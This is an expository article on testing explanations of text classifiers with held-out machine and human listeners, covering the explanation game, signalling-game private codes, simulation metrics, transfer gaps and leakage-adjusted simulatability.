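# Testing explanations of a classifier on held-out listeners and human simulators

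## Classifiers, explainers and listeners

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label film reviews as positive or negative, or news articles as world affairs or business. Most current classifiers for text are neural networks. They compute an answer from a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore built methods that supply an explanation along with the answer. Some highlight the words that counted most, and others write a sentence or two.

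One way to test an explanation is to give it to a person or a second model that has not seen the classifier's answer, and ask them to infer that answer. Using a model makes the test inexpensive. It also allows a new kind of training, in which the explainer and its reader learn together until the reader gets nearly every item right, but the two models can come to use words in ways that no one else does.

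### One message from start to finish

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe explanation as communication between a classifier, an explainer and a listener. The classifier takes an input and produces an output. The explainer receives the input, the output and, optionally, the classifier's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes before reaching its output), and composes a message. The listener, which Treviso and Martins call the layperson, receives the message and tries to recover the classifier's output. The explainer and the listener can each be a person or a machine. In these experiments, the message is a few words from the input, without their order. The machine listener is a linear model, which does little more than add up a learned weight for each word. Treviso and Martins deliberately kept it weak because a stronger listener might do well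 even with bad explanations.

One of their examples is a review of a documentary about the factories in China that make Mardi Gras beads. The reviewer calls the film excellent and great but also mentions the workers' "horrible pay". The classifier labels the review positive. One explainer sends the message "great excellent", and the listener answers positive, so the communication succeeds. A second explainer ranks words by how sensitive the classifier's output is to a small change in each one. It sends "hurt horrible a excellent couldn", and the listener answers negative. A less obvious failure involves another review that the classifier labels positive, for which the message is "funniest pointless worth". The review uses "pointless" to describe other films, but the listener sees the word without its sentence and answers negative.

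The score for a whole test set is the communication success rate, or CSR. Write $C$ for the classifier, $E$ for the explainer and $L$ for the listener. For test inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\}$$

where the term under the sum is 1 if the listener's answer equals the classifier's output and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not use the true label. One of the classifiers in the study called a review of a *Scarlet Pimpernel* film positive, although the dataset labels the review negative. The message included "excellent" twice, and the listener also answered positive. That counts as a success because the listener's task was to recover the classifier's prediction, even if it was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation method should work on a model's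 wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and that scoring against correct answers biases the evaluation towards what people think the model ought to do.

The two scores can differ widely. Treviso and Martins report results on Yelp reviews, where the task is to pick one of five ratings. A listener reading the ten words with the most attention (the weight the classifier's network puts on each word) matched the classifier 81 percent of the time but the true rating only 70 percent.

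A high CSR means little without a baseline. On the two-category news task, ten words picked at random from the article gave a CSR of 92 percent, while the best explainer for the same classifier reached just under 98. News articles are full of words that indicate their topic, so a listener can guess a competent classifier's answer without help from the explainer. Sending more words doesn't solve this problem. Treviso and Martins found that CSR rises with message length and then falls. A message consisting of the entire text makes the listener a second classifier and, as they point out, carries no information about how the original classifier behaves.

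### Signals that could mean anything

The three-party setup borrows from a model of language in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players want the receiver to choose it. Lewis started from Paul Revere's lantern code, which was one lantern if the British come by land and two if by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*).

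The reverse code would have worked just as well for Revere, and the same is true of signalling games in general. The sender and receiver can use any mapping from states to signals, as long as different states get different signals and the receiver interprets them accordingly. With three states and three signals, there are six such mappings, and each communicates the state perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because some other regularity would also have solved the problem, and it persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

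In the explanation game, the explainer is the sender, the state is the classifier's output, and the listener's act is its guess. If ten words are available in every review and the classifier has two outputs, there are $2^{10} - 2 = 1{,}022$ ways to divide the words between the outputs so that each output has at least one word. An explainer and listener that have settled on any one of these divisions get a CSR of 100 percent. Only a few of the divisions agree with what the words mean in English, and the CSR formula does not favour them. Researchers studying artificial agents that develop their own languages have encountered the same problem. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, that encouraging agents to communicate does not by itself produce a language with the characteristics of a natural one.

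Here is what can go wrong, with invented numbers. A classifier labels 200 film reviews, 100 of them positive and 100 negative, and every review happens to contain both the word "film" and the word "movie". The explainer sends "film" whenever the classifier says positive and "movie" whenever it says negative. Its co-trained listener, the partner that learned alongside it, has picked up this rule and gets all 200 right, a CSR of 100 percent. Now give the same 200 messages to someone who reads English and has never met the pair. Neither word is praise or blame, so the reader guesses, and gets about 100 right, or 50 percent. (A stubborn reader who decides at the outset that "film" sounds more respectful would score 100 percent by luck, and one with the opposite hunch would score zero. The 50 is an average over readers.)

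The explainer and its partner in this example share a private code, meaning a use of words that the co-trained listener decodes but an independent reader of the language does not. You can't detect the code from the partner's score, because that score would also be 100 percent if the explainer had sent "wonderful" and "dreadful". Distinguishing the two cases requires a held-out listener, which is a person or model that took no part in training the explainer. The transfer gap is the difference between the partner's score and the held-out listener's.

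Treviso and Martins call such an arrangement a trivial protocol and give messages made of punctuation or stopwords (very common words like "the" and "of") as examples. One of their precautions was to forbid stopwords in the messages of an explainer trained jointly with its listener. That rule would still allow "film" and "movie", which are ordinary nouns.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

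The task of recovering a model's output with the help of an explanation predates the explanation game. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed it as an experiment on people and named it forward simulation. A person sees an input and an explanation, and must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". They distinguished such experiments from tests that replace people with a formal proxy. A machine listener is such a proxy, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate after they had been validated on people.

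Later researchers changed the task, and with it what a good score means. When the task is to classify a review, Treviso and Martins give the listener only the explainer's message, so everything the listener knows about the review comes from the explainer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, observed that the original task is trivial for many explanation methods because the explanation gives away the classifier's output, a problem called label leakage. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs, and what it shows the user includes a predicted probability for the class. The user can then give the output without understanding how the classifier reached it. So Hase and Bansal had their subjects study a set of explained examples and then predict the classifier's output on new inputs without explanations,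 which required them to generalize from the examples. All these tasks are called forward simulation, but a private code that names the output would do well on the original task and Treviso and Martins's version if the subject were the explainer's partner, and would be useless on Hase and Bansal's.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed counterfactual simulation. In their version a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give some other output. They allowed for "related variants", and the variant that caught on comes from Hase and Bansal, who make the change themselves and ask the person to predict the new output. They preferred this because it scales better than collecting people's own edits. The term has that meaning from here on. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the task in symbols for a model that answers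 questions. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the model's answer to it, $e$ the explanation and $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ the changed input. A predictor $P$ guesses the model's answer to the changed input twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\mathrm{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\mathrm{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\mathrm{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

If the second guesses are right more often than the first, the explanation has helped. The increase in accuracy is the simulation gain.

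The predictor is given $y$ before it sees the explanation, which makes the task much harder to pass with a code. The explainer from the earlier example sends "film" for positive. Suppose a predictor knows that the classifier called a review positive, and must predict its output after an editor replaces "excellent" with "tedious". The predictor learns nothing from the message "film", even with the codebook. The message "excellent" could help, because it suggests that the edit removed the word the output depended on.

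In counterfactual simulation, an explanation may not apply to the changed input. Annotators in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) disagreed about whether an explanation settled the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did because it implied that one answers such questions by comparing lifespans, while others thought it did not because it gave no lifespan for either animal. To resolve this, the researchers asked annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and set aside the cases where it entails none.

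### What a stranger's success would show

All of these tests measure whether a listener can predict the classifier's output. People usually also want to learn from an explanation how the classifier arrived at that output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explainer trained to imitate human-written explanations may produce very plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

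Treviso and Martins present communication success as a criterion of plausibility. Even this modest claim fails for a co-trained listener, since using "film" to signal a positive review convinces nobody and still scores 100 percent. The claim is much more reasonable for a held-out listener. But a held-out listener's success is not a reliable sign of faithfulness, because in the film reviews such a listener sometimes succeeds with an unfaithful explanation and sometimes fails with a faithful one.

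Suppose an explainer sends the most flattering word in a review whenever the classifier's output is positive. Any English reader can infer the output from "excellent", but the explainer would send the same word even if the classifier had relied only on the director's name. Now suppose the classifier relies on "film" and "movie", because people who liked what they saw tended to write "film" in its training data. The message "film" is then faithful to this unusual classifier, but a new reader will do no better than chance at guessing the output from it.

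If a held-out listener can't use an explanation, the explainer may be writing in a private code, or the classifier's actual reasons may mean nothing to an English reader. Success rules out a purely private code, but the explainer may have only stated the answer in plain English. What either result shows depends on who the listener is, what they see besides the message, and whether they have to predict the output being explained or a new one.

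## An explainer and a listener trained together, then read by people

Most of the explainers that Treviso and Martins compare are fixed methods, and only the listener is trained. They also train an explainer and a listener together, then show the explainer's messages to people who took no part in the training. The study, presented at a workshop in November 2020, is early and small. None of the classifiers in the human test has much more than a million trainable weights, and only four people read the messages. They understood the messages almost perfectly on one task and very poorly on the other.

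The first task uses IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative. The second uses SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise, such as "A man sits at a table in a room", and a hypothesis, such as "A woman sits". The classifier predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). On SNLI, the explainer picks its words from the premise, and the listener sees those words along with the full hypothesis.

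### The training objective

The explainer reads the whole text with a network of the same design as the classifier's. For each word, the network computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers representing the word in its context. The explainer uses the hidden states to score the words, and the scores determine which words go into the message. Training adjusts the explainer's weights $\theta$ and the listener's weights $\phi$ together to reduce a sum of two terms:

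$$-\log p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid m) \;+\; \lambda \,\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2$$

In the first term, $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's output, $m$ is the message, and $p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid m)$ is the probability the listener gives that output after reading the message. This term is called the cross-entropy, or reconstruction loss. The loss is 0.01 if the listener gives the classifier's output a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01.

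Treviso and Martins call the second term the faithfulness term, and intend it to make the explainer take the classifier's decision process into account. Here $h$ is the average of the classifier's hidden states over all the words in the text, and $\tilde{h}$ is the explainer's prediction of that average from its own hidden states. Treviso and Martins set $\lambda$ to 1.

Training makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss, but a word that is either in or out of the message can't change by a small amount. A function called sparsemax solves this by turning the words' scores into weights that add up to 1. The more common softmax function gives every word some weight. Sparsemax instead picks the list of non-negative weights adding up to 1 that is closest to the scores in straight-line distance, and this list often contains exact zeros. With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives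 weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third word drops out, and the loss still changes gradually with the weights on the other two. After training, the message consists of the words with the highest weights, up to five for a review and four for a premise. In the human test, the messages averaged 2.7 and 2.8 words.

Two further precautions guard against trivial protocols. The first bans stopwords by setting the score of each of 127 common English words to minus infinity. The second limits how often the explainer receives the classifier's output during training, because an explainer that always received it could just send a matching codeword. The probability of receiving the output changes linearly during training and ends at $\beta$, which Treviso and Martins set to 0.2.

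### Why the reconstruction loss allows a private code

In the pair that uses "film" for positive and "movie" for negative, suppose the listener gives positive a probability of 0.99 when it reads "film", so the loss on a positive review is 0.01. If the explainer and the listener both swap the two words, the explainer sends "movie" for the same review, the listener still gives positive a probability of 0.99, and the loss is still 0.01. The loss rises, to 4.6, only if one of them swaps the words and the other doesn't.

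The same holds for any permutation $\pi$ of the words. Let the new explainer apply $\pi$ to every message, so that $E'(x) = \pi(E(x))$, and let the new listener undo it before reading, so that $p'(y \mid m) = p(y \mid \pi^{-1}(m))$. Then

$$-\log p'(\hat{y} \mid E'(x)) = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid \pi^{-1}(\pi(E(x)))) = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid E(x))$$

for every input $x$. The reconstruction loss therefore gives training no reason to prefer the English meanings of the words over any permutation of them. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, make the same argument about signalling games in general, and add that senders and receivers with different permutations can't understand each other. Using a simple listener doesn't help. A linear listener has a separate weight for every word and output, and it is exactly as simple after you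 exchange the weights for "film" and "movie".

The explainer can only send words that occur in the text, so a swap works only where the text contains the replacement word. On IMDB, a pair could hardly settle on "dreadful" as the signal for positive, because few positive reviews contain it. But an SNLI premise can go with any of the three outputs, depending on the hypothesis, so each of its words is equally available as a signal for all three. If this is right, a private code should form more easily on SNLI than on IMDB.

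Signalling-game researchers have measured what happens when agents with different codes meet. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained six agents separately, each playing both roles of a game with itself. A teacher and a student first see three numbers, one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. This gives the teacher a chance to demonstrate a code. Then the teacher alone sees one of the numbers again and sends a symbol, and the student has to say which number it was. Every agent played perfectly with itself. In 30 encounters between different agents the success rate averaged 39 percent, and guessing would give 33. The agents had each memorised a fixed code and ignored the demonstration. When Cope and Schoots shuffled the symbols at random in every training game, so that no fixed code could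 work, success with strangers rose to 96 percent. (Training with many partners is another possible remedy.)

English words, unlike the symbols in that game, already have meanings, but restricting a pair to good English isn't enough to make it intelligible to people. In one experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker had to choose among fluent captions that accurately described a target picture. Its co-trained listener could identify the picture, but human listeners did significantly worse. A similar gap between people and models can appear without joint training. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people formed conventions, as did pairs of large language models, but pairs of one person and one model consistently failed to.

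### What the precautions leave open

The hidden-state term does not break the tie between "excellent" and "film", because it compares averages of hidden states and doesn't include the message. The explainer chooses its words in a separate step, when it scores the hidden states. Two explainers with identical hidden states would have the same value for this term, but they could still score those states differently and send different messages. The term does push the explainer's network to represent much of what the classifier's network represents. That may help the explainer find sensible words and predict the classifier's output when it isn't given that output.

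The explainer's word choices suggest that the term had a limited effect on the message. On IMDB, the messages of two fixed explainers for the same classifier have an average overlap of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. One sends the words with the most attention. The other, called erasure, takes the word with the most attention, blanks it out, runs the classifier again and repeats. The jointly trained explainer's overlap with each of them is only 0.20. Its messages are shorter, which accounts for some of the difference, but it was clearly not just picking out the words that the classifier attended to most.

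The stopword ban still allows "film" and "movie", and a list of English words doesn't cover punctuation either.

Hiding the output also doesn't stop the explainer from encoding a prediction of it, because the explainer reads the whole text with a network as capable as the classifier. When Treviso and Martins set $\beta$ to 0, so that the explainer ended training without access to the output, the listener still matched the classifier on 93 percent of IMDB validation reviews. A code for the explainer's prediction would produce about the same agreement as a genuine explanation.

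### The human test

Treviso and Martins picked 200 items at random from each dataset and had two annotators read the messages for each. Their acknowledgements thank colleagues for taking part, so the annotators were probably not typical members of the public. The annotators saw each message's words in a shuffled cloud and had to predict the label. On SNLI they also saw the full hypothesis. They did not know which explainer a message came from, and they could tick a box if they were unsure.

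The table compares four explainers of the same classifier. In the first three rows, the machine listener learned from the explainer's messages, but the explainer never changed in response. All figures are percentages.

| Explainer | IMDB: CSR, machine | IMDB: CSR, people | SNLI: CSR, machine | SNLI: CSR, people | SNLI: people's accuracy on true labels | SNLI: people unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
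| Erasure | 94.0 | 89.25 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 25 |
| Gradient | 84.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 65.75 | 76.75 | 32 |
| Attention | 93.0 | 89.25 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 82.75 | 25 |
| Trained with its listener | 98.5 | 96.75 | 93.5 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 65 |

On IMDB the transfer gap is only 1.75 points. People did better with this explainer's messages than with those of any other explainer in the study, and 7.5 points better than with erasure or attention. The two annotators gave the same answer on 96 percent of the reviews, compared with an average of 85 percent across all the explainers. This explainer sent "great excellent" for the review of the bead documentary and "horrendous without" for one negative review. It mostly used words of praise and blame in their ordinary senses, even if the loss function allowed other uses.

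On SNLI, the transfer gap is 35.5 points. The jointly trained explainer had the best score with its own listener and the worst with people. Its annotators agreed on 71 percent of the pairs, compared with an average of 82 percent.

With 200 items, if you treat the two annotators' answers to an item as a single observation, the 95 percent margin on the human score is about 2.5 points either way for IMDB and about 7 points for SNLI. The IMDB gap could easily be zero. The margin on the SNLI gap is about 8 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. These margins only cover the choice of items. Two annotators per dataset is very few, and other people might have done noticeably better or worse.

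Joint training does not explain every gap between machine listeners and people. Another explainer in the study sends the words with the most attention in a different classifier, which has sparsemax built in. On SNLI, its machine listener scored 88.0 and people scored 68.25, a gap of nearly 20 points, even though the explainer was not trained with a listener. Unlike the people, the listener had seen many examples of which words go with which outputs. With one explainer, people instead beat the machine listener by almost 8 points.

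### Why people did so badly on SNLI

How bad a score of 58 percent is depends on what someone would score by guessing, which the paper leaves unclear. For comparison, Treviso and Martins also tested human highlights from e-SNLI, an extension of the dataset in which people marked the words that justified the true labels. e-SNLI has no premise highlights for neutral pairs, so they removed those pairs from the test set. They mention the removal only when describing the human highlights, and don't say whether they also removed those pairs when testing the other explainers.

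The agreement statistics suggest that it did. They include both the raw agreement between annotators, $p_o$, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw figure for the agreement $p_e$ that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

For erasure on SNLI, $p_o$ is 0.83 and $\kappa$ is 0.66, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.50. Across all eleven explainers it is between 0.48 and 0.54. Two people who spread their answers evenly over three labels would agree by chance a third of the time, and over two labels, half of the time. So the annotators seem to have used mostly two labels with every explainer, as you would expect if the neutral pairs had been removed. Heavily favouring one of three labels could give the same figure, but then the annotators could hardly have been right more than 80 percent of the time,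 as they were with nine of the eleven explainers. The annotated examples would settle the question, but according to *Sparsity, Explainability, and Communication*, the study's code repository, they are available only on request.

If there were two likely answers, guessing would give a CSR of about 50 percent, or slightly less, because the classifier can answer neutral on a pair with a different true label. People's score of 58 percent, plus or minus 7 points, is then not far above guessing.

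One possible reason is that people were solving the inference problem themselves instead of recovering the classifier's output. They were told to predict the label, and they could see the full hypothesis, so they could try to work out the right answer. The results support this. With each of the four explainers in the table, people's accuracy on the true labels of SNLI was 11 or 12 points higher than their CSR. On IMDB, where they saw only the message, their accuracy was lower than their CSR.

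But this can't be the whole explanation. The co-trained listener matched the classifier on 93.5 percent of the 200 pairs and the true label on 78.5 percent, so the classifier's accuracy on them must be between 72 and 85 percent. Someone who solved every problem correctly would match the classifier whenever it was right, and so would have a CSR of at least 72, 14 points higher than people's. People were also solving the problem for themselves when they read the other explainers' messages, so that doesn't explain why they did so much worse with this explainer's.

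Perhaps, then, the words were uninformative. The annotators found them so, since they were unsure about 65 percent of the pairs. The shortness of the messages doesn't explain this, because the human highlights also averaged 2.8 words, and with them people scored 83.25 percent and were unsure about 34 percent of the pairs.

However, the words were very informative to the co-trained listener. A machine listener can match the classifier about 74 percent of the time from the hypothesis alone. On the full test set, messages from the erasure, gradient and attention explainers raised this by only about 3 to 5 points, while the jointly trained explainer raised it by almost 20 points with fewer words. If the jointly trained explainer had found unusually good evidence in the premise, its messages should have helped people too. They didn't, and the most natural explanation is that the explainer and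 its listener shared a private code.

Another possible explanation is that the listener learned regularities in SNLI that are real but unfamiliar to people. If so, another machine could use the same messages without having been trained with the explainer. This could be tested with a listener trained on random selections of words from the premises, but Treviso and Martins didn't test the messages on any machine except the listener trained with the explainer.

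The few messages printed in the paper give mixed evidence on whether people can understand them. For the man at the table and the hypothesis "A woman sits", the explainer sends "man", and anyone can see the contradiction. For the hypothesis "The woman is riding a horse", it sends "cow horse fence inside", which leaves out both the woman and the riding, yet the listener correctly answers that the premise entails the hypothesis. In a third example, the premise is about an elderly woman climbing the stairs and the hypothesis is about an old lady walking up them. The erasure, attention and jointly trained explainers all send the words "stairs", "woman", "elderly" and "climbing". The attention explainer's listener answers contradiction, while the other two answer entailment. Word order plays no part in these messages, so the listeners received identical information and had learned to interpret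 it differently.

### Word entropy as a warning sign

Treviso and Martins also looked for a way to detect trivial protocols without human readers. Their measure was the entropy of the words that the explainer sends:

$$H = -\sum_w f(w) \log_2 f(w)$$

where $f(w)$ is the share of all the words sent that are the word $w$. An explainer that used $2^H$ different words equally often would have entropy $H$. They took a low value, which means that the explainer keeps repeating a small set of words, as a sign of a trivial protocol. They then trained explainers with several values of $\beta$ and measured entropy and CSR on the validation data:

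| $\beta$ | IMDB: entropy | IMDB: CSR | SNLI: entropy | SNLI: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.16 | 93.04 | 9.81 | 80.74 |
| 0.2 | 6.05 | 98.52 | 9.81 | 93.44 |
| 0.5 | 5.63 | 99.68 | 9.45 | 95.81 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 99.92 | 9.01 | 97.49 |

Giving the explainer more frequent access to the output raises the CSR and, for the most part, lowers the entropy. With constant access on IMDB, the listener is almost never wrong, and the explainer's vocabulary is equivalent to about 13 equally frequent words (assuming the published entropies are in bits). Treviso and Martins chose 0.2 as a compromise that gives a very high CSR and reasonable entropy.

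At that setting, entropy was misleading on both datasets. The IMDB explainer had an entropy of 6.05, equivalent to about 66 words, while every other explainer was above 9. This suggested a trivial protocol, but people understood it almost perfectly. The SNLI explainer had an entropy of 9.81, among the highest for that dataset, yet it was the one people couldn't follow.

Treviso and Martins attribute the difference in entropy to the texts. IMDB reviews are long and often repeat words like "good" and "bad" that correlate strongly with the label, while SNLI premises are short and have no such stock of words. That explanation makes sense, and it also shows why entropy is a poor test of whether people can understand the messages. A small vocabulary is readable if it consists of common words of praise and blame, and a private code can use a large vocabulary. Suppose the explainer and listener agreed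 that words beginning with a letter in the first third of the alphabet mean entailment, those in the middle third mean neutral, and the rest mean contradiction. The explainer could use thousands of different words, with very high entropy, and no reader of English could tell which label it meant.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had already criticised the use of entropy to judge communication between agents in games. Entropy doesn't account for the listener's response, and an agent that sends the same message whatever it sees will have low entropy. They concluded that entropy had "questionable utility as a metric".

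On SNLI, the entropy stays the same to two decimal places between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.2$, but the CSR rises by 12.7 points. The listener's accuracy on the true labels rises by only 4.8 points, so part of the CSR gain probably came from reproducing the classifier's mistakes. Well-chosen evidence from the premise would mainly help a listener find the right answer. To reproduce a mistake, the listener needs some signal of the classifier's output, and an explainer that is sometimes given the output can learn to send one. People only read messages from the explainer with $\beta = 0.2$, so it is unknown whether they would have found the SNLI messages easier to follow at $\beta = 0$.

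## How a test with independent listeners is built

Nobody knows whether an independent machine could have used Treviso and Martins's SNLI messages. Testing this would require a listener, a score, control messages and a sample of items. The choice of listener matters most, because some listeners can learn a private code during the test.

### Who listens

One option is a frozen model that has had no contact with the explainer, such as a general-purpose language model. You give it the message and the possible labels, and ask which label fits. It learned the meanings of words from ordinary text, and it can't pick up the explainer's habits during the test as long as the prompt contains no solved examples. Given a message in the "film" and "movie" code, this listener has to guess the label, as any other reader of English would.

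The drawback is that a frozen listener may fail on readable messages, because three loose words don't resemble the text it learned from. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out that a model trained on whole inputs is unpredictable when most of the input is hidden.

You can avoid this by training a new listener on the explainer's messages, with the classifier's outputs as the answers. For each explanation method they compare in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) train a new model with the classifier's architecture to predict the classifier's outputs from each text supplemented with its most important words or phrases.

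But a listener of this kind can score well on a private code. Suppose it trains on 1,000 messages from the explainer that sends "film" and "movie". It will soon learn the rule and get every new message right. Although it never trained with the partner, it learned the code from the same sort of examples. Its score measures learnability, meaning whether the messages are regular enough for a listener that is given the answers to learn to read them. Plotting the new listener's score against the number of messages it trained on would help distinguish readable messages from an arbitrary code, since a listener that already knows English should need few examples to use readable messages but will start at chance with an arbitrary code.

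Switching to another architecture doesn't solve this problem, because any network that can learn from labelled messages can learn a code from them. The switch does guard against quirks that two networks of the same design might share.

Some researchers use the classifier itself as the listener. They feed it only the words that the explainer selected, or the text without those words, and measure how its confidence changes. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that such a test is easy to game. They wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a program that detects whether the input is a whole review, only the selected words, or the review without them, and sets the confidence accordingly. Predictions on whole reviews stayed as accurate as before, but the average drop in confidence after removing the selected words rose from 0.18 to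 0.89 when the words were selected using attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 when they were selected at random.

People can't read a private code, so their results bear most directly on whether the meanings are shared, but they are slow. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used three of its own authors as listeners for 600 items. Each item needed three answers, from the input alone, the explanation alone and both together, so the test took 1,800 answers and still covered less than 1 percent of the data. Nobody saw the same item twice. People were better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by an average of 12.83 percentage points, so a result from one kind of listener may not hold for the other.

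### Transfer gap and simulation gain

Write $L_p$ for the partner and $L_h$ for a held-out listener who reads the same messages. Then

$$\text{transfer gap} = \mathrm{CSR}(L_p) - \mathrm{CSR}(L_h)$$

For the simulation gain, with a single listener $L$, inputs $x_n$ and explanations $e_n$, the formula is

$$\text{simulation gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{L(x_n, e_n) = C(x_n)\} - \mathbf{1}\{L(x_n) = C(x_n)\}\Big)$$

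The simulation gain can be measured for any explainer, but the transfer gap only for one that has a partner. The simulation gain is also more informative when the listener can see enough of the input to guess the output without the explanation.

The gain also depends on how you obtain the answers without explanations. Sun and colleagues train a second model that never sees explanations. Hase and colleagues use one model for both sets of answers. They found that a model that always gets explanations in training relies on them too much, and then does worse on the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. This makes the explanations look more useful than they are. To prevent this, they hide either the input or the explanation on a random share of the training items.

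A large transfer gap can come from a weak listener or from an explainer that uses a private code. Two experiments with invented numbers illustrate the difference. Each uses 200 film reviews and two equally common outputs, so guessing scores 50 percent. In experiment A, the explainer sends ordinary words of praise and blame, but the held-out listener is a small model that knows very few words. In experiment B, the held-out listener is capable, but the explainer mostly uses a private code. The last column gives each held-out listener's score on control messages, which other people have already read without difficulty.

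| | Partner | Held-out listener | Held-out listener, control messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak listener | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| B: private code | 98% | 60% | 94% |

The transfer gap is 38 points in both experiments, but the results with the control messages differ. In experiment A, the explainer's messages raised the listener's score 10 points above chance and the control messages raised it 12, so the explainer's messages were nearly as useful to this listener as messages can be. In experiment B, the explainer's messages also raised the score 10 points above chance, but the control messages raised it 44, so much more useful messages were possible. For a fair comparison, the control messages should describe the same items as the explainer's messages and be about as long.

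The control can show that a listener is weak, but the experiment would still need a better listener. With 200 items, the 95 percent margin on a score of 60 percent is about 7 points either way, so a difference between 60 and 62 is far too small to measure.

The human highlights in Treviso and Martins's SNLI test can serve as such a control. People did well with these highlights, so the listeners weren't weak. Hase and colleagues checked their paid online workers differently. They asked the workers to rate explanations, picked ten that contradicted the answers they were supposed to support, and discarded the responses of workers who had rated these ten highly. This removed about a quarter of the 1,200 responses.

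### Explanations that state the answer

An explanation can produce a large gain just by naming the output. In Hase and colleagues' data, one question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" is one of the choices. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This is leakage in plain English rather than in a private code, so any listener who reads English would get the answer and the transfer gap would be zero.

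Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, about 85 percent of the explanations that people wrote for these common-sense questions leak the answer, and about 97 percent of those for SNLI. What they want to know is whether an explanation also contributes something else. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a language model called T5 as the listener. T5 trains on the explanations and the classifier's outputs, then answers each test item three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it gets the classifier's output from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. LAS is the average of the simulation gains in the two groups:

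$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \mathrm{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items leak:

| | Items | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 630 (70%) | 882 (98%) | +28 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) | −10 |

The ordinary simulation gain is $(252 - 10)/1000$, or 24.2 points, while LAS is $(28 - 10)/2$, or 9 points. The adjustment makes it possible to see the harm done by the explanations that don't give the answer away, which is almost entirely hidden in the ordinary gain.

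Something similar happened in the real experiments on SNLI, where one explainer generated its explanations without being given the output. With these explanations, T5 matched the classifier on 93.72 percent of items, but the LAS was −15.83 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead T5. With explanations written by people, T5 matched the classifier on 98.36 percent of items and the LAS was 4.31.

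LAS gives the smaller group half the weight however small it is, which makes the measure unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models with two other random seeds, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. The score also depends on the listener. When RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, replaced T5, the LAS of the human explanations for SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 (±2.69), so the same explanations seem to have helped T5 but not RoBERTa.

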